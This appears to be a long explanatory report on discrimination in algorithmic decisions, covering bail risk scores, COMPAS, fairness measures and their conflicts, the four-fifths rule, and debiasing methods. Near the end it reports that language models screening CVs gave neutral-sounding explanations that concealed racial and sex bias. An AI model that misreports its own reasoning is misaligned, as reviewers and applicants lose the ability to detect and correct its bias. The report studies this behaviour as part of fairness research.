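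Albright thinks the recommendation made leniency safer for the judge. A judge's mistake is visible when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a jailed defendant would have behaved well. A judge who has followed an official recommendation can share the blame. Elections seem to have a similar effect, but towards detention. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote and returned to normal soon afterwards, with little change in defendants' misconduct.

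Stevenson and Doleac (2018) estimate that the median Kentucky judge overruled the risk-based recommendation about two-thirds of the time. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that the state's reform widened the racial gap in bail. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendation more often, and judges were more likely to override it for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white ones. So although the recommendation was the same for everyone with the same risk level, it helped white defendants more.

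Overrides could still be worthwhile if judges knew something the algorithm didn't, but most apparently don't. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a working paper on bail by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed it. A court could try to identify those judges from their records and learn from them, but a general right to override applies to every judge.

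Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues estimated in 2022 that following the score alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and white children, and that the workers' decisions narrowed it to 9 points. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better decisions, but it shows that human discretion can reduce a disparity as well as add to one.

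### Do people correct a biased recommendation?

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations, with or without advice from a simulated AI system. The CVs were of similar quality, and names and memberships signalled whether a candidate was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. People who had no advice, or unbiased advice, chose candidates from each group equally often. When the system favoured one group, people chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. Some followed the advice even though they thought it was poor. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made people up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes about the job.

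These participants had no company to protect and little to separate the candidates, so the advice may have decided their choice. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment that instead used 1,400 professionals in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory system or one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow both, and their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination. With the fair system, their choices were less biased by sex, although their own prejudices still had some effect. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the system.

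Judges ignored much of the advice they received, while the people in these experiments mostly followed it. Judges have years of experience and strong views about punishment, and their names are on their decisions. A recruiter who has to read 300 CVs in a morning is probably more like the people in the experiments. For that kind of work, an employer should expect the reviewer to pass on any bias in the system, and test the reviewer and the system together.

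### When everyone uses the same system

Human prejudice varies between employers, as the large American audit found, so an applicant unfairly rejected by one company has a reasonable chance elsewhere. If many employers buy the same system, that chance may disappear.

Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20% of the qualified applicants in group A and 30% of those in group B. If their mistakes are independent, all five will reject about 3 in 10,000 qualified applicants from group A and about 24 in 10,000 from group B. If all five use one system with the same settings, those numbers rise to 2,000 and 3,000. Separate audits of the five employers would not detect the change, because each employer still accepts 80% of qualified applicants from group A and 70% from group B, which passes the four-fifths rule.

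Real employers fall between these extremes. They share some prejudices even when they don't share software, and customers of one provider can set different requirements and cut-offs. It is also hard to say how concentrated the market is. Gao and colleagues write that virtually all Fortune 500 companies use Workday's screening software. That is probably too high, since Workday claimed about 65% of them as customers in 2025 across all its products. But products from competing providers may run on the same language model and so make some of the same mistakes.

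*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning* (2023), by Connor Toups, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, found that, across 11 collections of text, images and speech, commercial systems from different companies tended to fail on the same cases. When one company improved its system, most of the improvement was on cases that a competitor already got right. The paper also compared systems that diagnose skin conditions with human doctors. Both were less accurate for some skin tones, but only the systems' shared failures followed a racial pattern.

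One advantage of a common system is that its provider can correct a fault for every customer at once. But somebody has to find the fault first, and a rejected applicant sees only a series of refusals from apparently unrelated companies.

### When the promise holds

An automated system is most likely to reduce discrimination when the people it replaces or advises treat groups unequally and the outcome it predicts doesn't depend on their opinions. For example, whether a defendant came to court is a much safer outcome to predict than whether a manager liked an employee. An employer whose recruiters already treat equally qualified applicants alike has less to gain, and a system with a small bias could easily make its hiring more discriminatory.

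The organisation also needs a way to find out when it has turned people down wrongly. A bank could approve a small random sample of applicants just below its cut-off and see who repays. If it lends to 200 such people and only 12 fall behind, when the formula predicted 24, it has good evidence that the cut-off excludes people it should accept. It could then check whether the error falls mostly on one group, though it would need a larger sample to be sure. Some of the loans will go bad, which hurts both the bank and the borrowers, so the case for sampling is strongest near the cut-off, where the bank is least sure that it should refuse.

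Finally, the comparison has to cover the decisions people actually make. An agency can introduce a score in some offices before others, record every override and the reason for it, and compare what happens to each group. Virginia's judges used their score for years before researchers established that it had reduced neither imprisonment nor reoffending.

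## How is discrimination measured, and why do the measures conflict?

An auditor measures discrimination by comparing how a system treats different groups. The auditor can compare what share of each group gets the job or the loan, how often the system is wrong about each group, or whether its scores mean the same thing for each group. These measures often give different results for the same system. If the predicted outcome is more common in one group than in another, no realistic system can be equal across the groups on all of them.

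### How large is the gap, and could it be luck?

Suppose 120 men and 80 women take an employer's online test, and 48 men (40%) and 24 women (30%) pass. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, which is too low to meet the four-fifths rule in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). Under this rule, federal agencies generally treat a rate below four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's as evidence of "adverse impact", which the employer must then justify.

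A significance test measures how easily chance could explain the gap. Of the 200 applicants, 72 (36%) passed. If every applicant had a 36% chance of passing, the gap between men and women would still vary from one batch of applicants to the next. Its standard deviation, the typical size of that variation, would be √(0.36 × 0.64 × (1/120 + 1/80)), or about 6.9 percentage points. The actual gap of 10 points is 1.4 times as large, which statisticians write as *z* = 1.4. They usually call a result significant if *z* is at least 1.96, because chance produces a gap at least that wide only 5% of the time. Chance produces a gap of 10 points or more about 15% of the time, so this result is not significant.

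If 1,200 men and 800 women took the test and each group passed at the same rate as before, the ratio would still be 0.75, but the standard deviation would fall to 2.2 points. *z* would then be 4.6, and chance would produce a gap at least this large about five times in a million.

The four-fifths rule tests whether a gap is big enough to matter, and a significance test checks whether it is more than luck. Used alone, the four-fifths rule gives false alarms in small samples. If 120 men and 80 women are all equally likely to pass, the women's rate will fall below four-fifths of the men's about one time in eight. In large samples, the rule can miss real discrimination. The employers in Kline and colleagues' audit contacted Black applicants 92% as often as white ones. That ratio easily passes the rule, but with 83,000 applications, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A significance test,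 by contrast, can flag gaps too small to matter when samples are large. With a million applicants of each sex, it would flag pass rates of 40.0% and 39.8%.

Under the guidelines, a gap that passes the four-fifths rule can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a gap that fails may not count if the numbers are small and the result isn't significant. An employer with too few applicants can look at a longer period, or at what happened when other employers used the same test. It also helps to report a range for the gap. In the small sample, the data are compatible with anything from a 3-point advantage for women to a 23-point advantage for men. In the large one, the range is 6 to 14 points in favour of men.

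The four-fifths rule also gives different answers depending on whether the auditor counts successes or failures. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), Black police officers challenged a drug test based on hair samples. About 1.3% of Black officers and 0.3% of white officers tested positive, so Black officers passed 99% as often as white officers but failed about four times as often. A federal appeals court held that the officers needed to show only that the gap was statistically significant, not that it was large in practical terms. Other courts have put more weight on the size of the gap, so the outcome of a claim may depend on which court hears it.

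Measuring discrimination also requires choosing which stage of a decision to measure. Under the guidelines, the agencies will not usually examine each step of an employer's hiring process if the whole process shows no adverse impact. Software could therefore reject far more women than men at the first step without the agencies examining it, as long as later interviews favoured women enough to make up for it. A rejected woman can still sue over the software, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced final result is no defence for a discriminatory step.

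The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) gave guidance on applying these ideas to software. The commission now wants to withdraw from the guidelines themselves. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that it has sent the proposal to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the commission projected final action for November 2026, with effect from January 2027, and said that other agencies' use of the guidelines would not change. Auditors can keep using the four-fifths rule whether or not the commission withdraws, since it is only a rule of thumb.

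### What else the decisions can show

Selection rates don't measure whether the decisions were right. To check that, an auditor has to know what people did afterwards. Suppose a court uses a system that labels defendants as high or low risk, and an auditor follows 600 defendants from each of two groups.

| | High-risk label | Low-risk label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, reoffended | 210 | 90 | 300 |
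| Group A, did not reoffend | 140 | 160 | 300 |
| Group B, reoffended | 126 | 54 | 180 |
| Group B, did not reoffend | 84 | 336 | 420 |

Equal selection rates, also called statistical parity or demographic parity, require the system to label the same share of each group as high-risk. It labels 350 people in group A (58%) and 210 in group B (35%) as high-risk, so it fails this measure.

Error-rate balance requires both groups to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who were labeled high-risk. It is 47% in group A (140 of 300) and 20% in group B (84 of 420). The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders who were labeled low-risk, and it is 30% in both groups. The system does not meet error-rate balance because its false positive rates differ.

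A score is calibrated if people with the same score are equally likely to have the outcome, whatever their group. Predictive parity is a simpler version that covers only the people above the cut-off, taken together. In both groups, 60% of the people with a high-risk label reoffended, so the system has predictive parity. It isn't calibrated, because 36% of the people with a low-risk label reoffended in group A and only 14% did in group B. A score from 1 to 10 can also be calibrated at every point but fail predictive parity, if one group's high scorers are mostly just above the cut-off and the other's are mostly at 9 or 10.

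### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, made by the American company Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica examined its scores in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), Chouldechova reanalysed ProPublica's data on 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants whom the county had scored in 2013 and 2014. In the table, which uses these data, high risk means any score above 4.

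| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| High-risk label, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Low-risk label, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those with a high-risk label | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica relied on the two middle rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been labelled high-risk, and white defendants who did reoffend were more often labelled low-risk than Black defendants who did. Northpointe relied on the last row and replied that a high-risk label meant about the same thing for both races. Anthony Flores and colleagues, who also criticised ProPublica, showed that the scores were calibrated.

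Some critics thought ProPublica had set its cut-off too low, and suggested 7 instead of 4. Chouldechova found large differences in error rates at 7 as well. The differences also persisted among defendants with few previous offences and among those facing only minor charges. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

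These differences matter if a court bases sentences on the scores. Suppose it gives 3 months to everyone labeled low-risk and 15 months to everyone labeled high-risk. Among people who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve about 2.6 months longer on average than white defendants, which is the 12-month difference in sentence multiplied by the difference in false positive rates.

### Why both sides could be right

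Chouldechova showed that the four rows of the table depend on each other. The relationship takes four symbols:

- *p* is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends.
- *PPV*, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend.
- *FNR* is the false negative rate.
- *FPR* is the false positive rate.

In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend. The system gives a high-risk label to all but the false negatives, so it correctly labels *pN* × (1 − *FNR*) people. For each correct high-risk label there are (1 − *PPV*)/*PPV* wrong ones. (If the *PPV* is 60%, for instance, there are 40 wrong labels for every 60 correct ones.) Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate:

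*FPR* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *PPV*)/*PPV* × (1 − *FNR*)

In the example with 600 defendants in each group, the *PPV* is 0.6 and the *FNR* is 0.3 in both groups. Group A's base rate is 50%, so its false positive rate has to be 1 × 0.667 × 0.7, or about 47%. Group B's base rate is 30%, so its false positive rate has to be 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.7, or 20%. The difference follows from the base rates once the *PPV* and *FNR* are equal across the groups, even though nobody designed the system to treat innocent people in group A worse.

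The court could equalise the false positive rates by accepting a difference in another measure. If it keeps the *PPV* at 60% and brings group A's false positive rate down to 20%, the false negative rate in group A has to rise from 30% to 70%, so the system would miss most of the people in that group it is supposed to find. Chouldechova calculated that matching the false positive rates in the COMPAS data this way would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders. She thought it might be better in some cases to give up predictive parity, for example by using a different cut-off for each group. If a court accepts a small difference in *PPV*, it has much more freedom to bring the error rates closer together.

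Equal selection rates also conflict with predictive parity. Group B has only 180 reoffenders. If the system labeled 350 people in group B high-risk, as it does in group A, the *PPV* for group B could not exceed about 51%.

### A theorem about scores

Chouldechova's formula applies to a label based on a cut-off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, so the conflict doesn't go away if a court uses the full range of scores. They considered three conditions:

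- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who will not reoffend have the same average score in every group.
- People who will reoffend have the same average score in every group.

They proved that a system can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the system predicts perfectly.

If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, *p*. Let *x* be the average score of people in the group who won't reoffend and *y* the average score of those who will. Then *p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*, which rearranges to *p*(1 − *y*) = (1 − *p*)*x*. Unless the predictions are perfect (*x* = 0 and *y* = 1), *p*/(1 − *p*) = *x*/(1 − *y*). So if *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, *p* must be the same too.

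For example, suppose half of group A reoffends, and its risk scores average 40% for members who won't reoffend and 60% for those who will. If group B has the same two averages but only 30% of its members reoffend, its overall average score is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 60%, or 46%. The scores overstate group B's risk by an average of 16 percentage points.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of the theorem: a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the groups' base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. When base rates differ only slightly, a system may come close enough for practical purposes. The result applies to any method of scoring, so a judge who estimates risks in their head faces the same conflict. The theorem doesn't show which condition to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend one.

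### Choosing a measure by the harm

One way to choose between conflicting measures is to ask how each kind of mistake affects people. If a high score leads to jail or a fraud investigation, the worst mistakes harm innocent people, which is a reason to compare false positive rates. If a high score leads to extra medical care, mistakes harm the sick patients the system misses, so false negative rates matter more. Chouldechova notes that some American courts use risk scores to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending. A high-risk label can then be a benefit, so an auditor who found equal numbers of high-risk labels across groups would learn little about who is worse off.

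Equal selection rates suit some decisions better than others. Chouldechova thinks they make sense for hiring and admissions, where the law or an institution's own aims may favour equal representation, but finds them hard to justify for predicting crime. In medicine, Grazioso and colleagues consider error rates and the reliability of positive predictions more useful than selection rates.

This approach narrows the choice but often doesn't settle it. Jailing fewer people reduces the harm to innocent defendants but may increase the harm to crime victims, who often come from the same communities. People will weigh those harms differently. An organisation should at least choose its measure before it sees the results, because with half a dozen available it can usually find one that makes its system look fair.

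### Questioning the base rates

Another response is that the base rates may be wrong. Broward County's records show who was arrested again, but many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova cites federal figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police catch offenders from one group more often, recorded reoffending will differ between groups even if actual reoffending doesn't.

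This can make the measures show bias where there is none and hide it where it exists. Suppose 400 out of 1,000 people reoffend in each of two groups. The police arrest 320 of the reoffenders in group A, which they watch closely, and 240 in group B. A perfect system gives a high-risk label to all 800 reoffenders and nobody else. An auditor who uses arrest records will think that it wrongly labelled 80 people in group A and 160 in group B, for false positive rates of 12% and 21%, and will conclude that the system is biased against group B. A system trained on the arrest records would overstate group A's risk relative to group B's, but its scores would appear accurate when checked against those records.

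Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, accept that biased records are a serious problem with no easy solution. They suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers think are less distorted than arrests for minor drug offences. In Broward County, the police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel believe these figures reflect some real difference, itself a product of past discrimination, and that it is misleading to call a system unfair for detecting it accurately.

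Someone who accepts that the difference is real can still object to how a court uses it. A government might respond to high risk in a poor district by paying for drug treatment instead of jailing more people. This objection is about the decision, so changing the fairness measure won't resolve it. Auditors still need to check the records. An auditor who tested the health software in Obermeyer and colleagues' study only against cost records would have missed its bias.

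### The best prediction and a just cut-off

More radically, Corbett-Davies and Goel propose that organisations stop trying to equalise statistics between groups. An organisation would instead estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, choose a cut-off that reflects the harms and benefits of the decision, and apply it to everyone.

The risk cut-off for jailing a defendant depends on the harm of jail and the benefit of preventing a crime. If jailing a defendant does harm worth *c*, preventing a crime is worth *b*, and the defendant has a probability *r* of committing one, jail is worthwhile when *r* × *b* is at least *c*, so the cut-off is *c*/*b*. If preventing a violent crime is worth four times the harm of jailing someone, the court should, under this rule, jail defendants whose risk is 25% or more.

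Error rates will usually differ between groups even if a court applies such a rule perfectly. Suppose every defendant has a true risk of reoffending of either 20% or 60%, and the court jails everyone above 50%. Group A has 500 defendants at each level, and group B has 800 at 20% and 200 at 60%. In group A the court jails 500 people, including 200 of the 600 who would not have reoffended, so the false positive rate is 33%. In group B it jails 200 people, including 80 of the 720 who would not have reoffended, so the rate is 11%. The court has treated everyone with the same risk alike, and the rates differ only because group A has more high-risk members.

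The false positive rate can also improve for bad reasons. If the police arrested another 600 harmless people from group A and the court released them all, group A's rate would fall from 33% to 17%, although nobody in the group would be better off. In the Broward County data, Corbett-Davies and Goel made the false positive rates equal by deliberately blurring Black defendants' scores, grouping high-risk people with low-risk ones. Afterward, the scores were barely better than guessing. A randomly chosen Black defendant who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen one who didn't only 57% of the time, down from 76%.

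A more sensible way to equalise the rates would be to use different cut-offs for white and Black defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculate that, if 25% is the right cut-off for everyone, equal false positive rates would require cut-offs of 17% and 31%. The 17% cut-off would have to apply to white defendants and the 31% cut-off to Black defendants. (Their text reverses the two numbers, but their argument works only this way.) The court would then jail some white defendants who posed little risk, and release some Black defendants whose likely victims would often be Black too.

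Corbett-Davies and Goel don't think calibration is enough either. Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose risk of default is over 10%. In a mostly Black district, half the applicants have a risk of 5% and half have a risk of 25%. If the bank scores people by postcode alone, everyone in the district gets a score of 15% and is refused. The score is calibrated, as long as Black and white residents of the district default equally often, but the bank has turned away all the low-risk applicants by ignoring their incomes and credit histories. An auditor therefore has to check which information the bank could have used and didn't.

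Using all the relevant information can mean using a protected characteristic. In Broward County, fewer than 50% of women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. Women with a score of 7 were about as risky as men with a score of 5. A court that treats men's and women's scores alike will jail some women who are less dangerous than men it releases. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women, and its supreme court accepted this in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Title VII would stop American employers from using separate tools for each sex.

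The case for a single cut-off is strong when an organisation has good labels, detailed information and broad agreement about the harms and benefits of its decisions. It weakens when those conditions aren't met, as Corbett-Davies and Goel partly acknowledge. Jail may do more harm to some people than to others, and a bank's decisions may affect whole neighbourhoods as well as individual borrowers. A bank may also have too little money to lend to everyone who qualifies. An organisation that claims to have the best possible prediction may have only the most convenient one, as the manufacturer of the health software did.

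*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) makes a longer version of the argument, with more emphasis on consequences. It compares diabetes screening with college admissions. A doctor can test everyone who would benefit, and most people agree on what counts as a benefit, so the best estimate of each patient's risk is a good guide. A college has limited places, and people disagree about how to balance academic preparation against diversity. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that enforcing many popular definitions of fairness would almost always give a college a class that was both less diverse and less well prepared than it could have had. They would rather have the college state what it wants and choose the policy that comes closest. This makes the disagreement explicit, but somebody still has to decide whose preferences count.

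Lawmakers can easily write a fairness measure into law without noticing these problems. A 2019 Idaho bill, which did not pass, would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups. Where base rates differed between groups, a tool could have complied only by giving up predictive parity or by making no useful predictions.

### Which measure answers which legal question?

Part of the conflict between the measures disappears once a claimant or regulator knows which legal question they are answering, because the law doesn't require every kind of equality at once.

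| Legal question | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Did the organisation treat someone worse because of a protected characteristic? | Whether the decision changes when only that characteristic changes |
| Does a neutral rule disadvantage a group? | Selection rates, with a significance test |
| Does the rule serve its stated purpose? | Accuracy in predicting the right target, and calibration in each group |
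| Do innocent people in one group suffer more from mistakes? | False positive rates |
| Would another rule do the job with a smaller gap? | Selection rates and accuracy of both rules, on the same people |

A name-based audit can answer the question in the first row, but group statistics usually can't answer it alone. Selection rates suit the second question partly because they need no information about what happened to people later, so they avoid the selective labels problem. False positive rates do need that information, so a bank can't calculate one for the applicants it refused.

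False positive rates have no fixed role in the American three-step test. A claimant might use them to argue that a fraud score burdens one group unfairly, and a defendant might cite calibration in reply, as Northpointe did. The court would then decide which comparison mattered more. Grazioso and colleagues point out that neither the EU AI Act nor the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, specifies how to measure bias. European judges decide in each case whether a gap is serious enough to need justifying.

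Organisations often want to compare only people who are alike in relevant ways, such as applicants with the same qualifications. This can be reasonable. If more men than women apply for a driving job without the required licence, the employer should compare only licensed applicants. But Grazioso and colleagues warn that comparing people within categories can hide discrimination if the category is a proxy. The bank in an earlier example approved everyone in the north of the city and nobody in the south, where most of group B lived, so a comparison within each district would show no gap. Before accepting such a comparison, a court has to decide whether the category is a legitimate reason for treating people differently, which is much the same as deciding whether the rule is justified.

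### When nobody recorded people's race

All these measures require an auditor to know who belongs to which group, and many organisations lack this information. American lenders generally may not ask about race, except for certain loans such as mortgages. European privacy law places special restrictions on using data about ethnic origin and health, but not about sex or age. People may also decline to answer, perhaps because they fear the organisation will use the answer against them.

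The EEOC's guidelines ask employers to keep records of how their selection methods affect people by sex, race and ethnic group. If an employer hasn't kept these records and employs unusually few people from a group, the agencies may infer that its methods had an adverse impact. But the commission voted 2–1 in December to stop requiring large companies to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers each year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The commission had used those reports for six decades to look for signs of discrimination, although they couldn't show an employer's selection rates because they covered employees and not rejected applicants.

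Auditors who lack data on race can estimate it from names and addresses. The usual American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which Marc Elliott and colleagues published in 2009. It starts with census figures on the race of people with a given surname, then adjusts them for where the person lives. Suppose 40% of people with a surname are Black and 60% are white, and a person with that surname lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 5 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. Multiplying gives 0.4 × 5 = 2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the probability that the person is Black is 2 / (2 + 0.6), or 77%.

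These estimates are much better for describing groups than for classifying individuals, and their errors can make a gap look larger or smaller than it is. Suppose a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. If a fifth of the people in each estimated group belong to the other, and the errors are random, the measured rates will be 57% and 48%. The ratio becomes 0.84, so a practice that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass.

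The mistakes probably won't be random. A Black applicant who lives in a mostly white neighbourhood is more likely to be misclassified as white, and may well be richer than other Black applicants. The people whom the method identifies as Black will then be poorer than Black applicants as a whole, so the measured gap in approvals may be too large. Auditors can reduce the problem by using the probabilities instead of assigning each person to the likeliest group, but Jiahao Chen, Nathan Kallus and colleagues showed in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019) that this can still give the wrong answer. Asking even a small random sample of applicants for their race is worthwhile, because auditors can use the answers to check the estimates. Names and addresses reveal little about disability, so auditors may have to ask about it.

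### Small and overlapping groups

Equal results for each race and each sex can hide unequal results for people in both groups. Suppose 100 people in each of four categories apply for a job:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants selected | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 50% |
| White applicants selected | 30 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 50% |
| All applicants selected | 50% | 50% | 50% |

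An auditor can find no gap between Black and white applicants, or between men and women, even when an employer has selected Black women less than half as often as white women or Black men. Michael Kearns and others, whose work Grazioso and colleagues describe, call this "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to get a chosen result.

Checking every combination of characteristics quickly produces groups that are too small. With two sexes, six ethnic groups, five age bands and disability recorded as yes or no, there are 120 combinations. If 2,000 people apply, the average group has about 17 members. If the true selection rate for a group that size is 40%, the observed rate could easily be anywhere from 16% to 64%. If the auditor tests all 120 groups at the usual 5% level, about six will look significant by chance. Kearns and colleagues deal with this partly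 by giving less weight to gaps in smaller groups, which makes the results more reliable but the smallest minorities easier to overlook. An auditor can instead choose a few combinations in advance, based on where earlier evidence suggests a problem, and collect data on them for longer.

Decisions with more than two possible results raise a similar difficulty. A bank might refuse 20% of each group, which looks equal, but offer its cheapest loan to 40% of one group and only 20% of the other. Auditors often simplify such decisions by comparing one result with all the others combined. Grazioso and colleagues show that this can hide differences among the combined results, and propose measures that keep every result separate.

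### After the system goes live

A system that passes a test before launch may not stay fair. Amsterdam's corrected fraud model treated Dutch and foreign applicants almost equally in testing, then wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often in its live pilot. The pool of applicants may change, for instance because an employer starts advertising somewhere new. The connection between inputs and outcomes may also change. If a factory closes and most of its workers belong to one ethnic group, people whom a bank scores at a 10% risk of default may have a real risk of 12% in one group and 18% in another, although the formula hasn't changed. A provider may also update the language model inside a product.

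Organisations can notice some of these changes sooner than others. An employer can compare selection rates every month, but a bank that predicts missed payments over two years has to wait two years to check its calibration fully. Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. An employer that tests 120 men and 80 women each month and uses only the four-fifths rule should expect one or two alarms a year about women's pass rates, even if men and women are equally likely to pass. It could combine several months of results before acting, although a sudden change would then take longer to show up. If the provider's update notes give the date of a change, the employer can compare the months before it with the months after.

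## Can a less discriminatory system be found that works as well?

A less discriminatory system usually exists, and developers who look for one can often narrow the gap between groups with little or no loss of accuracy. But the methods that narrow it most also tend to rely most on information about race or sex, and using that information can itself be unlawful.

### Correcting a scoring system

Reweighting corrects the past cases before training by changing how much each one counts. In the earlier example, the bank counted each approval in group A as 6/7 of a case and each approval in group B as 6/5. The weight for each combination of group and label is the share of all cases it would make up if group and label were unrelated, divided by its actual share. Half of the bank's applicants belonged to group A, and the bank approved 60% of all applicants, so approvals in group A would have made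 up 30% of cases if the two were unrelated. They made up 35%, so their weight is 30/35, or 6/7. The developer then trains the system as usual, and the bank can use the finished formula without knowing a new applicant's group.

If the labels record prejudice, the reweighted system will look less accurate when tested against them, although its decisions may be better. If the labels are right, reweighting makes its decisions worse. The correction may also not last, as happened in Amsterdam.

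A developer can instead change what the trainer looks for. A trainer normally searches for the formula with the fewest errors. With a fairness penalty, it searches for the lowest total of the error rate plus λ times the gap between groups, where λ is a number the developer chooses. Suppose the trainer has three models to choose from:

| | Wrong decisions | Gap in selection rates | Total if λ = 0.1 | Total if λ = 0.5 |
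|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10% | 20 points | 12 | 20 |
| Model 2 | 10.5% | 8 points | 11.3 | 14.5 |
| Model 3 | 13% | 0 points | 13 | 13 |

The trainer picks Model 1 with no penalty, Model 2 with a small penalty, and Model 3 with a large one. Removing the first 12 points of the gap lowers accuracy by half a point, and removing the last 8 lowers it by another 2.5 points.

The trainer needs to know each past applicant's group, but the finished formula can score new applicants without this information. The trainer can reduce the penalty by rewarding traits that are more common in the disadvantaged group. If more women than men list netball as a hobby, the formula may give points for netball, which doesn't help women who don't play it.

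The last stage at which a correction can be made is after scoring, by adjusting the cut-offs. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that reverses the least certain decisions first. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, and so accepts 300 of 500 applicants from one group and 200 of 500 from another. To close the gap, the bank refuses the 50 people in the first group who are closest above the cut-off and accepts the 50 in the second group who are closest below it. If these 100 people have chances between 45% and 55%, each reversal makes a correct decision about 5 percentage points less likely on average, so the bank will make about five more mistakes in 1,000 decisions.

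Dai and colleagues tried this on three public datasets. On the credit and health data, removing the whole gap in selection rates lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On the income data, it lowered accuracy by slightly more than two points. These figures are a best case, because the method picks each decision separately, and ordinary training might never produce a formula that makes the same decisions.

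Setting different cut-offs for each group reduces accuracy only slightly, but it is the hardest correction to defend in law. The bank has to know each applicant's group when it decides, and two people with the same 52% chance of repaying can get different decisions because they belong to different groups. That is direct discrimination, and Title VII expressly forbids employers from using different cut-offs by race or sex.

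### Correcting a language model

The easiest way for an employer to correct a language model is to add an instruction to the prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tried four instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. These stopped working reliably once the prompt included realistic context, such as a description of a real company's culture or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Averaged over the four instructions, the gaps in interview rates then reached 12 points. The models explained their decisions in neutral-sounding terms, so their written reasoning did not reveal the bias. In Keita and colleagues' 2026 study, the prompt about fairness training only partly remedied the gap in pay.

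Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' activations, the long lists of numbers a language model computes as it processes text. They gave each model short invented texts about people of different races and sexes, and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages gives a direction in the space of activations that represents, say, race. When the model reads a CV, the edit moves its activations along that direction to the midpoint between the two averages. If the average position is 3 for texts about Black people and 1 for texts about white people, the edit sets it to 2 for every applicant.

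The edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 in all of them. It also reduced bias when the CVs had no names and indicated race only through the alumni network of a college such as Morehouse, which is historically Black. On a test of general knowledge, scores fell by less than half a point for two of the models and by 1 to 3.7 points for versions of Gemma 3. The researchers need information about race and sex to find the directions, but the edit is the same for every applicant.

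A cruder edit can badly damage a model. When Karvonen and Marks set the position to zero instead of the midpoint, some models could no longer give valid answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025) reports that changing selected neurons reduced gender bias and preserved other abilities, but that two of the other methods tested left a model doing little better than guessing on reading questions.

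An employer can edit a model this way only with access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial products unless the provider makes the edit. The edit also changes only how the model responds to race or sex. It wouldn't stop a model from rejecting everyone who has been out of work for two years, even if most of those people were women.

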